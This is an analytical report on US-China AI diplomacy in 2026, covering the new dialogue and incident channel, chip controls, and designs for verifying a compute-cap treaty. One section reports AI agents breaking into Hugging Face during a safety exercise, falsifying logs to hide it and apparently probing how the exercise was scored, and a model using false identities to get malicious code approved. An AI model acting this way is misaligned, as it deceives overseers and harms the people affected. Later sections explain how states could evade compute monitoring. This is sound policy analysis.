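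Four months passed before officials met. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that they would meet before Xi's visit to Washington. They did so during trade talks that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first session of the AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two governments had not held an official AI meeting since Geneva, more than two years earlier.

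### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit produced the first written commitments on AI between the two governments under Trump. They published separate texts, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quote:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
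| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed "to establish" one for SI incidents | Agreed "to establish" one for AI incidents |
| The name | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China keeps "AI" |

The two texts match closely on what the governments promised. The dispute over the name is minor but shows how each side handles a difference. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry, when asked about "super intelligence", said it "respects the US side's wording". This was polite and required no concession, since the ministry did not agree to use the term. A disagreement about the word "incident", which neither text defines, would matter much more.

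The United States and China have only agreed "to establish" a channel. The White House text doesn't give a start date, list the events that require a warning or say who would answer. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Under that standard, each government would decide for itself what threatens its own security or the other's.

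Experts interviewed by VOA suggested what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the two countries would likely use it if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Chan would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and thinks both leaders should quickly learn of any incident that affects nuclear command.

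A channel with Triolo's trigger could carry frequent warnings about minor intrusions, while one with Chan's might carry none until people had been hurt. A government that has lost control of an agent can reduce the danger of retaliation by admitting it. The other side would need some evidence, though, because a government that had ordered an attack would also have good reason to call it an accident.

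Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, or it might not know about them. California has such a requirement, but the US federal order of June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation. The US government could therefore promise to warn China about an incident that an American company had no federal duty to report.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Washington summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. A military line might help if an AI incident looked like an attack, but it would reach different people from a channel run by AI specialists or trade officials.

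### Shenzhen, November 2026

Speaking in New York on 10 November about Trump's next meeting with Xi, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to cover tests on advanced models before their release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day, The Straits Times reported, Bessent described their understanding on military AI in two ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

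Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, 2026). This covers civilian as well as military AI, so it is broader than Bessent's account. It is also weaker evidence of an agreement, because it describes what Xi proposed and does not mention military decisions. The two accounts are compatible, but they do not show that both leaders accepted the same wording. The understanding is at most a political promise, and a commander in either country would still need national orders to know what it forbids.

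At the APEC leaders' meeting the same day, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He also called AI "almost completely good" but said his country had to manage AI's "bad elements" carefully. In September, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service, he had told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen their cooperation on it. These positions are compatible if cooperation means talks and voluntary safeguards, but they would be hard to reconcile if it meant a treaty cap, since a cap is meant to control AI.

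It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. The leaders discussed AI at their summit, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, but neither government seems to have published an account of a separate session, an agreed definition of an incident or a date for opening the channel. China's Commerce Ministry had given the end of November as the deadline, so officials had some days left after the summit.

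Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami. No agenda for AI talks there has become public. The United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, so any commitment is more likely to come from the two leaders than from the whole group. It would help the incident channel if, in Miami, each country named an office and the two agreed on a short list of events that require a call.

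### Whether the incidents of 2026 brought the two sides together

Several AI systems took serious actions in 2026 that their operators had not intended. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the exercise was scored. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in June. In August, news came out that an Anthropic model had created false identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

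These incidents fell short of full loss of control, because people could still stop the systems. OpenAI identified its agents only after the attack on Hugging Face was over, and then moved to contain them. Such a delay is dangerous between rivals. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking. A text from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University makes the same point about AI cyber incidents in general.

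Anthropic's Mythos model is a better explanation than the incidents for Trump and Xi's agreement in May to hold talks, because the incidents happened later. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for the movement to restart talks. The two presidents had met in Busan in October 2025, also during a trade truce, without setting up an AI dialogue. They agreed to one seven months later, five weeks after the Mythos announcement. Other things had changed too, but the comparison suggests that evidence of a new danger mattered.

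The incidents probably affected what the two sides agreed in September. In May, Bessent had talked about keeping models away from criminals and terrorists. By September, American officials were proposing a system of alerts, which would be most useful if a government's own companies lost control of a model. Soon afterwards, Bessent said that future talks might cover uncontrollable autonomous agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This change of subject is better evidence of the incidents' influence than the timing alone. Still, the governments might have proposed an incident channel anyway, since it is an obvious step for rivals and the Cold War hotline was a familiar model.

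### Trade bargaining and personal diplomacy

China and the United States discussed AI as part of their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places the September session within the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, and the Commerce Ministry counted the agreement on AI among that round's results. The same summit produced lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a two-month extension of the trade truce. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, so both leaders may have welcomed an AI dialogue as something new to announce.

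There is no public evidence that either side made a trade concession in return for the AI dialogue or the incident channel. Such a concession seems unlikely, because both required little of either side. Trade could have more influence from now on. Bessent and He lead the AI talks because they lead the trade talks, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, the people who would discuss an AI incident would be busy with a tariff war and might not be speaking to each other. A trade dispute would be less likely to disrupt a channel between technical agencies.

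Personal diplomacy also helped. In Shenzhen, Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump told him that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. All the bilateral AI commitments since 2023 have come from meetings between the two countries' presidents. Governments save up announcements for summits, so this pattern exaggerates the leaders' role. But a Chinese decision to discuss AI with Washington needs Xi's approval, and Trump has been able to agree to talks that many in his party would have attacked under Biden.

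Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks. If so, American willingness depends partly on that lead and might shrink as China catches up, which is when an agreement would matter most. An understanding based on two men's friendship is also unlikely to last long. Trump's party lost control of Congress in the November elections, and his term ends in January 2029.

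The evidence suggests that fear of new AI abilities helped put the subject on the agenda and influenced its content, while the trade truce and the summits gave the governments a convenient way to act on that fear. The fear did not lead them to give anything up. Between the Geneva and Beijing meetings, scientists in both countries repeatedly published warnings about catastrophic risk, but the two governments held no official talks on it.

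### Chips, copied models and access

Each government says that the other's conduct limits how far cooperation can go, and chip controls are the oldest dispute. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Beijing sees this as an attempt to hold back China's development. In September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each use their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, which politely restated the objection his officials had raised in Geneva.

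The American Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November, even though the leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent justified this by saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. According to The Straits Times, he said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence. China was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own, and he thought it was probably many years behind.

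His observation about the H200 weakens a common proposal to trade chips for safety commitments. If China prefers to build its own industry, an offer of second-rate chips won't secure many commitments. Better chips might, but the United States would be giving a rival the means to train more dangerous systems in return for promises it could not check. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) also expect further controls to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the controls may slow China now but leave the United States with less influence over Chinese AI later.

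American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models by distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Companies commonly use distillation internally, and from outside it can be hard to distinguish from heavy use, so the scale of the copying is disputed. Asia Times expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda in Washington in September, but the published outcomes on AI do not mention it.

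The accusation affects safety talks. If a Chinese company can copy much of an American model's ability by training on its answers, American officials will be reluctant to give Chinese testers access to it. They may also argue that restraint by American companies would slow both countries, because the copies would improve more slowly too. On that view, the United States would risk less by pausing than supporters of racing usually claim, provided that Chinese companies do depend on copying.

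China has a matching complaint about access. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their own software. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that none was Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June, the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the restriction on the version with more safeguards but still limited Mythos to approved American users.

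The restrictions had a security purpose, but they also confirmed Beijing's fear that American firms would deny it such tools while its networks stayed exposed to a danger both countries faced.

### Suspicions that limits would favour the other side

In September 2026 several leaders of American AI companies called for slower or more closely regulated development. The American and Chinese governments both initially suspected a trick. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, and Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage.

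At least one government was wrong about whom the limits would favour, but each had some grounds for suspicion. The leader would lose more progress in a pause but would also keep its lead. Amodei gave Beijing a further reason for distrust by arguing in the same essay that China must not become the dominant AI power. Both governments softened their language before the summit, which was enough for a dialogue but would not be enough for a cap.

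Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators say Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Chan gives the opposite explanation, that Trump agreed because he felt secure in his lead. The difference matters because a Chinese official who thinks the Americans are negotiating from weakness will wait for better terms.

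The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Guo called the dialogue an important pathway for global AI and wanted the United Nations to have a central role. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang Yi said on 23 October that the two countries should discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had already written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan. Washington might therefore be satisfied with an agreement between the two countries alone, but China could hesitate to accept American terms without the support it expects from poorer countries at the UN.

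### How far to engage

MacCarthy and Schonander make the most detailed case for modest talks. They want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks. The agenda would cover cyberattacks, help with weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. It would leave out export controls, China's access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop publishing open models, which users can download and modify. Neither country would offer anything in return for action by the other, and the two would not seek a treaty or even shared norms.

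This approach can work even when the countries distrust each other, because an engineer can adopt a better test without believing that the other country has adopted it too. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who wants tighter chip controls, agrees that the talks should stay on safety and leave the controls out. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about how each country sees the risks is the "low-hanging fruit".

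But an exchange in which neither side asks the other for anything can change what either side is willing to do only by persuading it. MacCarthy and Schonander would also avoid discussing open models, the subject on which one country's choices most affect the other. If a Chinese company published a model that could help someone make a pathogen, American testing methods would protect Americans only if the company used them and acted on the results. They argue that Beijing would see pressure on open models as an attempt to weaken China's industry, and they note that the Trump administration encourages open models too. A request limited to models that failed an agreed biological test would be harder to dismiss on those grounds.

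Others want more from the dialogue. Triolo thinks it could become a crisis mechanism in which the two governments define red lines on cyber operations, biological security, military escalation and the theft of models. McGuire has written that the talks should aim for agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities, but he does not expect such agreements soon. At a panel after the Washington summit, he said that its limited results might already be near the most the relationship could support, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

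The incident channel seems to require more agreement than MacCarthy and Schonander allow. The two governments cannot warn each other reliably unless they share at least a small norm about what deserves a warning. The incidents of 2026 are also an argument for wider cooperation, because one of the victims was Australia, which a line between Washington and Beijing would not have warned. Chinese proposals for wider rules address that gap, although Beijing also has an interest in rules that weaken American control of the technology.

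Opponents of engagement also have a serious case. China could use technical meetings to learn what American models can do and how their makers protect them. It might agree to talks mainly to gain time, or to argue that a country seeking cooperation on safety should not restrict chip exports. Officials could also wrongly assume that silence on a channel meant nothing had gone wrong. The Geneva meeting produced no agreement, and in 2023 China's defence minister refused an American call during the dispute over the balloon.

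These objections are much stronger against some kinds of engagement than others. A warning that an agent has escaped can say little about how the agent works, and a country that keeps watching for escaped agents itself is no worse off with a false or missing warning than with no channel. Joint testing of the most capable models would expose far more. The argument that China wants time is strongest against an agreement under which the United States slowed down first, and nobody in either government has proposed one. McGuire's position shows that a person can distrust China, want stricter chip controls and still favour talks on safety. Such a person would judge talks by what American negotiators had to reveal or give up, which so far has been very little.

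## Designs for binding limits and ways to check them

The United States and China have not yet promised each other anything about AI that inspectors would need to check. If both governments became worried enough to want a cap on AI development, they would need many inspectors to check it. With today's methods, each country could probably find the other's largest data centres, but it would have to send inspectors inside to be confident about what the chips were doing. Small hidden projects would be much harder to find, and they become more dangerous as AI gets cheaper to train.

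### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, has published an unusually detailed design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) contains the text of a possible treaty and a commentary on each article. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

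Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections. In an emergency, this body could change the treaty's limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

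The treaty's central limit is on the computation used to train a model. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve a run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Developers also could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

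This cap is a tenth of the training computation at which European law presumes a systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model, and because better methods can produce more capable models with the same amount.

Under the proposed treaty, governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared sites that inspectors could visit. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, since developers could otherwise keep improving AI without using more computation. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis,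 would remain unrestricted.

A government accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the government give up hardware. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb the offending project, and the others would promise not to retaliate. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

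The consensus rule is a serious weakness because the Council would have to approve any inspection of a suspected secret site and would also decide whether a state had broken the treaty. As written, China or the United States could apparently block an inspection on its own territory, much as the Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council protected it from complaints about biological weapons. Negotiators could deny the accused state a vote, though either government might then refuse to sign.

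Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they admit that the political will does not exist. They expect leaders who understood the danger to want such a treaty, although those leaders could still prefer to get the technology first.

### Ways to check compliance

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, divide the problem into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that nobody is doing large-scale computing in secret. A cheat would exploit whichever check was weaker. The main methods differ in what they can detect and in how much they would tell a rival:

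| Method | What it could detect | What it would reveal to a rival | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip registers | Missing or diverted chips | How much computing power a country has, and where | Companies keep sales records, but a shared register is only a proposal |
| Satellite images and power use | Large undeclared data centres | Little that spy satellites cannot already see | Yes, for large sites |
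| Meters built into chips | How much computation each chip performs | Possibly details of the work, unless the design hides them | No secure version |
| Network taps and power sensors | Differences between declared and actual use | Data passing between chips, unless a trusted device analyses it privately | Mostly proposals |
| Repeating part of a declared training run | False statements about how a developer trained a model | Code, data and copies of the model | Still research |
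| On-site inspection | Hidden chips, or chips running when they should be off | Layout and security of the site | Routine for nuclear plants, not for AI |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any size | Whatever the person knows | Could start soon |

Counting chips is easiest at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. But China's own chip industry is growing and would have to accept monitors too.

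Chips already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. Their timetable is inconsistent, because the treaty gives governments 120 days to declare every cluster, but the commentary expects registering clusters of 16 chips to take until the second year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests reducing the work by first excluding hardware that could not support a large training run, such as personal computers.

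Finding a data centre does not show what it is being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

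Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, more countries may be making advanced chips. Ansari argues that the meters need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

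Devices outside the chips could work with existing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checks that both sides could trust, but so far it is only a schematic design. Limiting cable speed is a cruder measure that may be useful sooner. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a large model than to run one, so inspectors could insist on cables that were fast enough for running models but too slow for training them.

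Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until engineers improve them substantially. Until then, states would depend heavily on people. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer would have much less protection at home than an American one. The MIRI draft would offer asylum to informants and their families, so each government would have to let its rival shelter people who had revealed its secrets.

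### What an inspector would need to know

Suppose a company declares a training run on 1,000 H100s under the MIRI draft treaty. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the 1,000 chips perform about 10¹⁸ a second. A ten-day run uses about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which the treaty allows with approval. A twelve-day run uses just over 10²⁴ FLOP, which the treaty forbids.

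To check the total, an inspector needs to know how many chips took part, how long they ran, how much of their capacity was used and what they were doing. The company could keep the chips busy for 14 days and claim that they spent four of those days answering customers' questions. If that claim were false, the run would have used about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and broken the cap.

A six-day run that uses about 5 × 10²³ FLOP is permitted if the developer trains a new model from scratch but forbidden if the developer continues training an old one, because the limit for further training is 10²³ FLOP. Both runs could use the same chips for the same time and draw the same power.

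Under one proposal, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The inspector picks two neighbouring copies at random, repeats the training between them on computers that both governments trust, and checks whether the result matches the later copy. She also checks that the earliest copy contains random numbers instead of an existing model. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might still prepare code and data to deceive this test. The inspector would also be handling the model copies, code and data, which are what a rival would most like to steal.

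Negotiators would use a count of training operations because nobody can reliably predict, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Even an accurate count would not show whether the model was dangerous.

### How a compute cap weakens

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, a hundred times the MIRI cap. A developer could train it within the cap after a little more than four years at the slower rate, or after less than 14 months at the faster rate.

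The treaty's limits on research are supposed to slow this progress, but they are hard to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing declared training runs for new methods. Such reviews would not catch a government that both developed and used the methods in a secret data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, so inspectors could interview many of them. But interviews would help much less if AI systems were doing the research.

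Many small sites could also be used to get around the cap. A site with 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and would not have to be on the register. A hundred such sites would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. Training one model together, they would reach the cap in about a week if they were as efficient as a single data centre, or in about ten weeks at a tenth of that efficiency. The treaty forbids linking sites like this, but inspectors would first have to discover the link. Barnett suggests lowering the size limit for undeclared clusters, restricting their memory or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A skilled adversary might evade the traffic checks, and a lower size limit would require more intrusive searches.

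A low cap leaves some time to respond. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would break the 10²⁴ limit in twelve days, but with today's algorithms it would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. Intelligence agencies might find it before then.

The cap has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI draft, notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government that deleted such a model might still be unable to prove that no copy remained, so inspectors would have to watch even small clusters. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously create this problem, but models have become much better at AI research since then.

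### Narrower agreements and steps without a treaty

An agreement that covers fewer dangers, such as the Strategic Foresight Group's proposed compact, should be easier to negotiate but not necessarily easier to check. Baker and colleagues point out that checking compliance with very different AI rules poses much the same problem, because inspectors must first establish which models, data and code a developer has used.

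A ban on publishing dangerous weights would be easier to check, because each government could download and test the other country's published models. These tests would reveal nothing about a secret military model. Without inspections, a narrow ban that covered secret work would be hard to verify, as the Biological Weapons Convention is.

Governments can also take modest steps without a treaty and see whether the other side responds. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that Trump's preference for deals based on interests instead of values could help. They think export controls can only delay China's progress toward very powerful AI, so Washington should try to reduce shared dangers while it competes. It could fix flaws in widely used open-source software, which would protect every country, and reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine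 the Communist Party's rule.

Brundage and Werner expect that checks on any commitments would probably involve tracking computing power. As a model, they suggest the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An AI version might let each side test its instruments on a small cluster training a harmless model, so that both could see whether the methods worked before either country's security depended on them.

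Scher and colleagues also describe a six-stage path to their treaty. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. In the second, they would open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of very large training runs. The incident channel that the two governments promised in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, although they have not made the first-stage promise on cyberattacks. Neither country would have to give up much in the first two stages, so success in them would be weak evidence that either would accept a cap.

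Some proposals would start with the companies. The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for ways to coordinate a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

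Evaluators could warn the public if an American company was cutting corners. But Beijing would have little reason to rely on evaluators that American companies had admitted on their own terms, and Washington would want similar access to Chinese companies. Even if American companies slowed down together, they would still face Chinese competitors. Amodei's plan therefore depends on its last step, which needs the same kind of verification as a treaty.

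### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence that would require neither trust nor a signed agreement. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival getting close to dominance through AI could spy on the project, secretly sabotage its training runs, attack it openly through computer networks or, ultimately, bomb its data centres. To make escalation less likely, the paper suggests that governments spell out these steps in advance and build data centres away from cities.

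Critics doubt that states would detect a dangerous project in time. A breakthrough in algorithms might leave no sign visible to satellites, and a government could spread its computing over many sites or keep copies of its model elsewhere. It is also unclear how much progress should trigger an attack. Ordinary commercial development could look like a bid for dominance, and if the two sides set different thresholds, one might attack a project that the other thought was permitted.

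The threat of sabotage could also cause the war it is meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and think it especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. A government that expected sabotage would also have reason to hide and protect its data centres, which would make later inspections harder. Supporters can reply that states will consider sabotage with or without a written doctrine, so clear warnings are safer than improvisation. This is a good reason to discuss the danger, but it gives weaker support for relying on the threat to keep the peace.

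The MIRI draft depends partly on the same threat, but its numerical limits and declared sites would give both governments a clearer idea of what might provoke an attack. Scher and colleagues cite cyber and military attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the bombing of Iraq as precedents. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both do, so each might doubt that the other would carry out the threat.

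### Objections to a strict treaty

If neither power would dare to attack the other, it is unclear what would enforce the cap between them. A supporter can answer that the threat of resuming the race might be enough, because each country would keep its chips under the MIRI draft and could quickly restart its own programme if the other cheated. In an assurance game, early warning matters more than punishment. But the chips would also let a cheat move quickly. Scher and colleagues considered this danger and chose to keep the chips because they are useful for safe work.

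Inspection would also expose secrets, and the draft's protections are incomplete. Inspectors could not take data from a training site, and military sites could have more automated checks and fewer visitors. But for any run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to show the technical body all its code and training data, and that body would have to share everything it received with both Washington and Beijing. Permitted runs would use only listed techniques, so the code might contain few secrets, but the data could still be valuable. Baker and colleagues want devices that confirm compliance without revealing the underlying information, but engineers have yet to build and test many of them.

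The treaty would also concentrate power. Two governments would decide how far the rest of the world could develop AI, and they could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. They would also track AI researchers, and either government could use this as an excuse to watch its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race is worse, because superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people with unprecedented power. This reply is strongest if somebody is likely to build superintelligence soon and keep control of it. Baker and colleagues offer more practical safeguards. They would limit monitoring to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any action that disables chips.

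A long halt would also delay any advances in medicine and science that better general-purpose models could bring. The draft would preserve some of these benefits by allowing existing models and exempting safe applications. Scher and colleagues argue that the remaining benefits don't justify even a 10% chance of extinction. A government that put the chance at 1%, or expected other safeguards to work, could reasonably prefer a shorter pause. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, and their treaty would allow the halt to end early. But the Council would have to agree, so either government could keep the cap in place after the other had decided it was safe to lift it.
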